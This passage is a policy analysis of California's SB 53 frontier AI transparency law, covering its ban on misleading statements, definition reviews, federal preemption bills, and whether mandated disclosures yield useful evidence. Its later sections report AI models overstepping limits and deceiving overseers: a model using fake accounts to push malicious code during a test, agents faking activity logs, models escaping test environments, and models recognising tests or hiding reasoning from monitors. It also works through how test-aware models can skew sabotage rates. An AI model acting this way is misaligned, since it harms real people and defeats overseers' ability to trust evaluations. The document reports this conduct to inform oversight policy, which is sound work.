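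Yet the deception claim targets OpenAI's reassurances, and the company's admissions matter because they appear to contradict those reassurances. A company that described its failures and promised less would have little to fear from a law against misleading statements, though its admissions could still help prove a nuisance. The ban therefore gives companies a stronger reason to drop confident claims of safety than to hide their doubts, and readers lose little when a claim like "our models are safe" disappears from a website.

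The greater loss would be to informal research. Scientists often post early results that later turn out to be wrong, and those posts help others find mistakes quickly. The exception should protect an honest post that explains its limits, but a legal department may still delay it for weeks. The ban may also encourage phrases such as "we take safety seriously," which are almost impossible to prove false.

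So far, the largest companies have not stopped publishing. In September 2026, eight months after the Act took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI both released long system cards that included embarrassing results. This is limited evidence, because the state had not yet sued OpenAI and nobody knows what the companies would have published without the ban.

A company could also argue that the ban violates the First Amendment. That argument is weak for advertisements and product descriptions, because the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court applied the same principle to Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. A system card or a blog post about a company's own safeguards is similar, since customers may rely on it when choosing a product.

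The objection is stronger for an executive's essay on whether advanced AI threatens humanity, which is closer to political debate than to selling a product. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that the Constitution never protects false statements. California could answer that the Act is much narrower, since it covers only a developer's material statements about its own models and conduct and excuses honest, reasonable mistakes. Courts could avoid most of the conflict by applying the ban to factual claims a company can check, such as whether it ran a test, but not to broad predictions about AI.

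The case for the ban is strongest for checkable facts, such as test results. Outsiders usually cannot repeat a company's tests or read its internal records, so without the ban a company could invent a passing score and gain an advantage over a rival that reported a failure. With the ban, employees who know that a public claim is false also have a specific violation to report to the Attorney General.

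## How the definitions can change and when federal rules take over

The Act requires very little of companies that its definitions leave out. Lawmakers wrote those definitions in 2025 for a technology that changes every few months, so they told the Department of Technology to review three of them every year. They also allowed one kind of federal rule to replace California's. Congress could displace the Act altogether, and a bill now before the House of Representatives would probably do so.

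### The yearly review

By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the department must assess recent evidence and recommend whether and how to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Section 22757.14, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, sets a goal for each definition. "Frontier model" should cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover well-resourced frontier developers.

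The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It should also prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can check, and that let companies find out early whether the Act covers them. No obvious measure does well on all three criteria.

| Measure | Can a company tell early? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
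|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually, though later fine-tuning can push a model over the threshold | Fairly, once it is clear what to count | Only roughly in most cases |
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | No, because the model has to exist first | No, because scores depend on how testers run the model | Yes, if the model and the tests are available |
| Spending on AI development | Usually | No, because companies must decide which costs to include | Only if the company publishes detailed accounts |
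| Revenue | Usually | Yes | Yes, for listed companies |

Requiring developers to publish their compute figures would be the easiest way to make the threshold checkable. But this would create a new duty rather than change a definition, so the department would have to go beyond its assignment to recommend it.

The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as is consistent with the Act's purposes. No such federal definition exists yet, but the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how hard alignment could be. It uses the same compute threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations, but a different test for large developers. Over the preceding 36 months, a developer would need to have had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

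An independent laboratory that earns $60 million over three years, spends $2 billion developing AI and trains a frontier model would be a large developer under the federal test but not under California's. A retail group with yearly revenue of $40 billion that spends $400 million training a frontier model, and nothing else on AI, would be a large developer under California's test but not the federal one. The department could recommend changing California's definition to include the laboratory. It would have a harder time justifying a change that excluded the retail group, which is plainly well-resourced.

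The department can only report its recommendations to the Legislature, which can adopt them, change them or do nothing. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028, a year after the first report is due. If the computing power used for the largest training runs keeps growing about fivefold a year, a threshold based on evidence from late 2026 could be badly out of date before it took effect.

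That delay matters because commentators expect a lot from the review. Orrick presents it as the remedy for "scope creep," in which a fixed threshold covers more and more developers. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Act's value will depend partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. Both points assume lawmakers will act on the advice.

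The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are not on the list, although the Hugging Face intrusion raised more doubts about the incident definition than about any of the three listed definitions. The Legislature can amend these two definitions at any time, but it will not receive a yearly report on whether to do so. Changes to the listed definitions would still affect them indirectly. For example, if lawmakers lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations, an injury caused by a stolen model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would become a reportable incident.

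### Public input and the first report

The California Department of Technology collected public comments through an online form with a field for each of the three definitions. It said it would review only comments submitted through the form before June 1, 2026. Commenters therefore could not address the Hugging Face intrusion or the FRONTIER Act, which both came in July.

The department also told people not to submit confidential or proprietary information. This instruction is sensible for comments the department might publish, but it excluded some of the most useful evidence. For example, a company that had trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and kept the figure secret could not use the form to explain how the threshold affected it.

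The department reserved the right to publish every response with the sender's name, but the submissions do not appear to be public, so it is unclear which changes developers, academics or open-source groups asked for. The first report does not appear to be out either. California's register of agency reports listed none under *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in early August 2026, and the deadline is still several weeks away.

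Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, worried that a company such as Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, for customer service. Curl suggested counting all the computing behind a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. The enacted text already addresses most of this worry, because a company must itself use more than 10^26 operations to qualify. It is harder to dismiss Curl's opposite concern, that companies such as the coding-tool maker Cursor could build on open-weight models and release products near the frontier while using far fewer than 10^26 operations themselves.

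Curl also proposed counting the teacher's training compute when one model learns from another. Under that rule, a student trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier model if its teacher had used 3 × 10^26. This would close the distillation gap, but a company that learned from a rival's model would often not know how much compute the rival had used. Almost any new model also learns from chatbot text on the public web, so the rule would need to set a minimum amount of learning from a teacher before the teacher's compute counts. California could borrow wording from the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders can extend to later models trained "in substantial part" on a restricted model's outputs.

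Anyone who wants to change the definition will have to persuade the Legislature as well as the Department of Technology, although Curl describes the department as able to update the definition itself.

### How a federal reporting standard can replace California's

The Act lets developers follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's own. The text of section 22757.13, also on Counsel Stack, sets out the procedure:

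1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard declares this to Cal OES.
3. From then on, California treats the developer as complying with "this section" to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
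4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the Act.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must revoke it if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

The words "this section" limit the developer's relief to section 22757.13, which contains the duty to report incidents. A developer that followed a designated federal standard perfectly would still have to publish a framework and transparency reports, send California summaries of internal-use risks and avoid misleading statements, because those duties are in section 22757.12.

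The consequences of failure are worded more broadly, since a developer that misses the federal standard violates "this chapter," meaning all of the disclosure rules. Suppose Cal OES designates a federal rule that requires companies to report any theft of model weights to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and a developer declares that it will follow the rule. Thieves then copy one of its models, and the developer reports the theft after 10 days. California's own rule would have required no report because nobody was injured, but the developer has still violated California law by reporting to the federal agency a week late.

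It is less certain that the developer would pay a penalty, because the Act's penalty clause covers failure to report an incident but does not expressly mention missing a stricter federal deadline.

A designation could have an even stronger effect on guidance, which companies are normally free to ignore. Once a developer declared it would follow a designated guidance document, California could enforce the document's reporting standards against it. A cautious company might therefore prefer the state's narrow definition and 15-day deadline, even if that meant sending similar reports to two governments.

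California could lose information, because a designated federal standard does not have to require reports to the state. If every large developer switched to the federal standard, Cal OES might learn of serious incidents only when a federal agency chose to share them. Cal OES can avoid this by not designating a standard, since the Act says only that it "may" designate one.

Cal OES does not appear to have designated a standard. Its reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, mentioned none in August 2026, but the agency might announce a regulation elsewhere. There also seems to be nothing suitable to designate, which is stronger evidence. A June 2026 executive order lets companies give the federal government early access to their models, but CSIS describes this arrangement as voluntary and as covering access before release, not incident reporting afterwards.

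### Preemption and federal contracts

Under this procedure, California decides whether to accept a federal standard, and each developer decides whether to use it. Congress can preempt state law without the consent of either. When it validly does so, the state can no longer enforce the preempted part, even if the federal rule is less strict. A federal statute could preempt the whole Act, including the framework duty, or only its incident rules.

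The Act itself preempts local regulation of frontier models, so San Francisco cannot add its own disclosure rules (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, 2025).

If a frontier developer's contract with a federal government entity strictly conflicts with one of the Act's requirements, that requirement gives way as far as the conflict goes. If the Defense Department bought access to a model under a contract that forbade the company from revealing how the model performed on certain classified tests, the company could leave those results out of its transparency report but would still have to publish everything else the Act requires. A contract that merely allowed the company to keep the results secret would not create a strict conflict, because the company could comply with both the contract and the Act by publishing them. An agreement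 with a private defense contractor would not qualify for the exception.

A company could abuse the exception if an agency agreed to its request for broad secrecy clauses. Even then, the exception would protect the company only where the contract and the Act actually conflicted, not in its dealings with the public about its other models.

### Executive action and lawsuits

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws since before Newsom signed SB 53. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine whether state rules interfered with its work. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible funding limits for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for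 a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

None of this has suspended the Act. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, and losing federal money would put pressure on California without changing what the Act requires of developers. The FCC route looks especially weak against SB 53. The agency asked whether state AI laws effectively prohibit telecommunications services, and requiring developers to publish a safety framework seems unlikely to stop anyone from providing those services. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) announced that California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general had sent the FCC an objection. They argued that AI is an information service and that the agency has no authority to regulate such services.

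The task force might argue that California burdens interstate commerce by regulating models that companies train and sell across the country. The US Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork, most of which came from pigs raised in other states. The federal government would have a much easier case if Congress had passed a statute displacing the Act.

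There appears to be no lawsuit against SB 53. xAI has challenged a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what data they used to train their models. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block that law and that California has asked the federal appeals court to uphold the decision. The outcome could affect SB 53, since both laws force AI companies to publish information they might prefer to keep private. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, so it would be somewhat easier to defend against complaints about disclosing them.

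### Bills in Congress

After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, members of Congress began to pair preemption with federal safety rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois.

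LawAI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI but opposed passing it as written. It wanted Congress to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

Obernolte and Trahan followed with the FRONTIER Act in July, joined by two more sponsors from each party. It would add a good deal to what California requires.

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
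|---|---|---|
| Changing who is covered | The Legislature may raise or lower thresholds after yearly advice | A Commerce Department official may raise thresholds by regulation but not lower them |
| Frameworks | No minimum standards | Minimum requirements set by federal regulation |
| Outside checks | None required | Yearly compliance audits for large developers; continuing assessment for very large ones |
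| Theft of weights, or loss of control, without injury | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No power | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order |

The very large developers in the table are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. They would have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, a question no California official can currently ask them. A provisional emergency order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding that the danger remained.

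In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives SB 53 as an example of the laws this clause is meant to cover. California might argue that its obligations are not new, since they took effect before the federal bill. The summary shows that the sponsors meant the clause to cover them anyway, but a court would start with the clause's wording.

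The bill would leave generally applicable state laws in place, so it probably would not end California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on such laws. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and enforce some of the new duties. Whistleblower protections are less secure. The bill's summary does not expressly target them, but the Act partly protects employees who report violations of its disclosure rules, and that protection would mean little if the rules no longer applied. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the federal rules.

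The House sent the bill to committee on July 23, and it was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By then, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. It would also let the government block the release of some models, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

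In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 remains fully in force.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single federal rule object to having different laws in each state. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a uniform standard that would give developers clear rules while protecting Americans from catastrophe. The same model reaches customers in every state, so there is little reason to make its developer explain the same risk in several formats. The federal government also has classified intelligence and security experts that a state emergency agency lacks, and an order to stop using a dangerous model would work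 better nationwide than in California alone.

The patchwork of state laws on frontier models is small so far. New York's and Illinois's laws closely resemble California's, so a company can reuse much of the framework it writes for one state in another. The differences will grow once New York's more detailed requirements and Illinois's audits take effect, and Michigan and Massachusetts are considering their own bills. Even so, a company that spends billions of dollars on a model can afford to prepare a few extra documents, so the cost of compliance is a weak reason to remove state rules before there are federal ones.

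Opponents of preemption such as Bonta's office argue that states often hear about harmful practices first and can respond faster than Washington. CSIS describes state laws as test beds whose results Congress can use. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in SB 53, which would not exist if Congress had imposed its ten-year ban in 2025.

According to Davis Polk, Governor Newsom noted in his signing statement that there were no national AI safety standards and signaled that California should revisit the Act if Congress adopted them. That is reasonable if the federal rules are at least as strong and already working. On paper, the FRONTIER Act would be stronger than SB 53 in most respects. But its thresholds could only rise, so federal officials could never extend it by regulation to dangerous models trained with less computing, and states could not fill that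 gap with their own transparency rules.

The timing of preemption could cause a more immediate problem. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. If preemption took effect on the day the president signed the bill, companies could spend that year with no enforceable framework. Congress could prevent this by keeping state duties in force until the matching federal ones begin, and by letting states add requirements on matters the federal law doesn't cover.

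## Judging whether disclosure produces useful evidence

Supporters of state AI laws say Congress can learn from these laws before it writes a national rule. Congress can learn from California's only if the Act's disclosures contain evidence that lawmakers would otherwise lack. Since the Act sets no safety standard, much of its value depends on this evidence.

### The argument for disclosure

The reasoning behind the Act comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's working group published in June 2025. The report starts from the "evidence dilemma," a term from the *International AI Safety Report* for the risk that lawmakers will write useless rules if they act too early or run out of time if they wait for proof. In response, the working group recommended policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, incident reporting and access for outside researchers.

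AI companies hold most of the information about their models' abilities and risks. The working group argued that a government with some of this information could buy AI more carefully, write better rules and use its limited enforcement staff where they were most needed. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index to show how much was missing. The 14 major developers in the index scored an average of 47 percent for disclosing information about risks and 31 percent for disclosing information about safeguards.

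The Legislature adopted this reasoning in the Act's findings, noting that developers' voluntary reporting had been uneven. The California Assembly's analysis describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations through transparency. The Act also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

### The historical cases

The working group drew much of its argument from other industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packages, and weak federal regulation later overrode stronger state measures. Much of the evidence became public through lawsuits. The companies settled with the states in 1998 for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

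Oil companies also knew more than they admitted. A 1968 report commissioned by their trade association linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

The internet's designers built the early network for a small, trusted community. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's program, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. The security flaws remained when the network became commercial, and by then they were much harder to fix.

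The working group also gave examples of rules that worked, including pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. The US government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design. Seat belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year without making cars less useful.

These cases support different kinds of law. Tobacco and oil companies found dangers and concealed them, so a ban on misleading statements and a duty to summarize risk assessments might have helped. Neither requirement would have helped if the companies had chosen not to investigate. The 1966 warning shows that a disclosure law can require too little to make much difference. Seat belt rules and building codes required manufacturers and builders to take specific measures, so they are better precedents for SB 1047 than for SB 53.

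The working group acknowledged that the comparison with AI has limits. It did not accuse AI companies of sharing the motives of tobacco or oil companies. It also noted that people can protect themselves in a car by wearing a seat belt but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

These cases led the working group to its principle of "trust but verify." It warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence exists. The Act made disclosure mandatory but left outside assessment optional, so its record tests only part of what the working group recommended.

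Disclosure can improve policy only if companies run assessments that reveal real dangers and report the results truthfully, in a form that readers can compare. Someone with the necessary skills then has to read the reports, and lawmakers have to act on what they learn.

### Whether companies run informative assessments

The leading developers tested their models extensively in 2026, but they had also done so before the Act, which leaves most testing decisions to them. Their tests did not always reveal problems in advance. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in September because of incidents during cybersecurity tests that its earlier assessment had not predicted.

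One such incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but had left real internet access on. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

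Anthropic then ran simulations to test whether its newer model was safer. It found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company cautioned that the simulations did not predict real-world behavior. In October, Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain the improvement, or the newer models could have detected that they were being tested.

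### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize a test. It matters for the Act because a summary of test results is only as reliable as the tests. The California working group warned in 2025 that models could often detect when they were being evaluated, and that evaluations might therefore underestimate the harm they could do after release.

The problem has since become more serious. AISI concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its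 thoughts. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

The 96 percent figure may include cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test and then acted as it would have anyway. Anthropic's 43 percent figure, from its own audits, measures something narrower. cheema explains that an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's belief that it was in a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. Anthropic's comparable figure for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32 percent.

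Even the 43 percent figure does not reveal whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests for sabotage, and its model suspects a test in 960 of them. The model commits sabotage in 1 percent of the runs where it is suspicious and in 20 percent of the runs where it is not:

(0.96 × 1%) + (0.04 × 20%) ≈ 1.8%

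The company could accurately report a sabotage rate of 1.8 percent. But if the model suspected a test in only 10 percent of its real work, the rate there would be ten times higher:

(0.10 × 1%) + (0.90 × 20%) ≈ 18%

A model that sabotaged 1.8 percent of its work regardless of its suspicions would be far safer but would produce the same published result, so readers of a summary could not tell the two models apart.

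The company could publish separate sabotage rates for suspicious and unsuspicious runs, but the model was unsuspicious in only 40 runs. If the true sabotage rate in such runs were 5 percent, there would be a 13 percent chance of seeing no sabotage in 40 runs. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent, the company would need about 300 unsuspicious runs with no sabotage. At this level of suspicion, that would take about 7,500 runs in total. The unsuspicious runs might also involve easier or less tempting tasks, which would distort the comparison. A better method is to suppress the internal signals associated with the model's suspicion, repeat the same tests and see whether its behavior changes.

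A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias results in either direction. A model that thinks it is playing a harmless game might attack a computer that it would leave alone if it believed real people depended on it, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger.

Tests of knowledge are less vulnerable to a model that suspects it is being tested. Such a model can deliberately fail a virology question, but it cannot correctly answer a difficult one without the necessary ability. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon, while a low score is weak evidence that it could not if the model suspected a test. Developers judge the risk of loss of control using tests of how a model chooses to behave, and a model can fake a good result on those.

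A model's written reasoning will not always show whether it suspects it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models that AISI tested could solve only six-minute problems this way. A model that can do so much unwritten reasoning could also work out that it is being tested without writing that down. Anthropic says in its August Risk Report that its assessment is limited by the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

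Developers could make their results much easier to interpret by disclosing how often the model recognized a possible test, how they measured this, and what happened when they suppressed that recognition. The Act requires a summary of "results," which does not clearly include any of this information, so a developer can comply while omitting details that could reverse a reader's conclusion.

### Whether reports are truthful and comparable

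No court has found that a developer violated the Act's ban on misleading statements, but accurate statements can also leave readers with the wrong impression. In its September 22 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its pace of development. Six weeks later, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and Anthropic soon announced that it had met its own threshold.

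These statements can all be true because they cover different dates and measure progress differently. But someone who read only the September card would have had little warning that the company was so close to a threshold it considered important.

In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) makes the broader accusation that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important facts, such as cases of models acting without authorization. There were several omissions in the past year, but too few companies have opened their records to outsiders to show that the pattern is consistent.

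The reports are hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold for help with known biological weapons, but they define it differently, so a model might cross one company's threshold but not the other's. The Act does not require the companies to explain how the two relate.

### Whether anyone capable reads them

Public reports have attracted skilled readers. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared five of Anthropic's system cards with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they were. Two days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) published *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed critique of the model's system card. In one heading, he accuses the company of "gaslighting" readers about the risks of automated research.

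These readers can find contradictions and ask why a test is missing, but they cannot repeat most of the work. Evaluators with access to the models can do more, but developers decide who gets access. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before releasing it, although AISI had tested Mythos 5 and later tested Mythos 5.2. California could not have required Anthropic to provide access.

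The public cannot judge how well the state reads the confidential reports, because Cal OES has not published any analysis of the internal-use summaries.

### What the public learned, and how

The table lists some of the most important information about frontier AI risks that became public in 2026.

| What the public learned | How it came out | Did the Act require publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Which safety promises large developers must legally keep | Their frontier AI frameworks | Yes |
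| OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks | OpenAI's system card | Probably, as an assessment result |
| Anthropic had become less confident that its models were aligned | Anthropic's system card | Probably, as an assessment result |
| OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and agents had faked activity logs | Announcements by both companies and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research | No |
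| Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a test | AISI's incident report | No |
| AI had sharply accelerated Anthropic's research | METR's voluntary assessment | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in a test | AISI's December report | No |

The Act deserves partial credit for the system cards. Both companies published such cards before 2026, so they would probably have disclosed some of the same results without it. The Act adds a requirement that large developers keep publishing even when the results are embarrassing. This may prove valuable, but the first year offers little evidence because the leading companies have not tried to stop.

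Most of the information about incidents came from victims, outside investigators and a foreign government. Other countries have had similar trouble getting this information through legal reporting duties. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and suggests that uncertainty about what the EU duty covers may partly explain why.

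Any such table omits incidents that nobody discovers, so it cannot show how much remains hidden. Cal OES may also have received useful confidential reports. Its first yearly summary of incidents could change this assessment.

The working group wrote that the effects of transparency are diffuse, indirect and hard to measure. For example, a company might test more carefully because it must publish the results, but outsiders would not see the difference. Researchers could look for such an effect by repeating the 2024 index's scoring and comparing developers that the Act covers with similar ones that it does not.

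### Whether policy responds

California's government responded quickly in 2026. Newsom issued the September executive order amid alarm over AI incidents and revived parts of the bill vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations that followed two months later would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) links the plan to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

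In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) trace much of November's alarm to METR's report on Anthropic. They also report that Representative Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that month, which added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement.

Evidence therefore did influence policy, but the most influential evidence came from outside the Act. This supports the working group's view that lawmakers need better information, but gives less support to the idea that developers' own summaries can provide it. The Act did help indirectly, because officials gave lawmakers a specific gap to close when they concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the Act's reporting threshold.

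The November recommendations still need legislation, and Moses notes that a bill generally needs an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote to take effect before the following January. Two laws from 2026 will increase the supply of outside auditors more slowly. SB 813 requires the state to set criteria for its voluntary auditors by May 1, 2027, and AB 1405 creates a mandatory register of AI auditors in 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo audits, which Illinois will require from 2028.

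### Four views of the Act

The Carnegie Endowment's November report by Ziosi and others is a guide to putting the Act into practice. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, compares the three state laws in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Reason Foundation, a libertarian organization, defended a narrow law soon after Newsom signed the Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in November 2025 that the Act would be inadequate as a national standard.

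| Source | View of disclosure | Main reason | How the first year bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziosi and others | A critical first step that other policies must follow | Lawmakers need evidence, and someone has to verify it | Outside evaluators produced much of the best evidence |
| AEI | The right starting point | AI changes faster than detailed rules can | Several tests became too easy within months |
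| Reason Foundation | Better than SB 1047, if the information proves useful | It leaves companies room to experiment | Public reports were useful; the value of the confidential ones is unknown |
| ARI | Insufficient | Companies had themselves reported growing biological risks and misuse in cyberattacks | The Act did not require OpenAI to contain its models |

All four accept that disclosure has some value, but they differ mainly over whether it can be enough while the evidence remains incomplete. The Reason Foundation praises the Act for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms." That view is hard to reconcile with the California working group's argument that lawmakers can rely on sound predictions as well as observed harm. The group argued that nobody had to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that one could do enormous damage.

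Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense when the first accidents are small and people can learn from them, as with the Hugging Face intrusion. A pandemic virus made with a model's help might not be that kind of accident, so ARI's argument is strongest for biological weapons. ARI's evidence also supports disclosure, because companies' own warnings about their models helped make the case for stricter rules.

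Ziosi and others believe the Act gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. This is generous, given how little Cal OES can demand beyond a summary. They also call for stronger outside evaluation, better information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. Some contributors to the Carnegie report helped develop the "trust but verify" approach, and several have since changed jobs. Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the report before moving, but these connections are relevant when weighing its assessment of the approach.

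Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (January 2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method. It scored the Act against ten principles, including safety and accountability, found only partial or vague alignment, and called the Act "foundational but limited."

The Reason Foundation worries that companies will have to file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, making useful information harder to find. The Act does let companies choose another reasonable schedule. But the foundation also predicted that if reporting became a routine formality, lawmakers might turn to stricter measures. California is now considering such measures because the past year's public reports, though often informative, did not reveal the incidents that alarmed lawmakers most.
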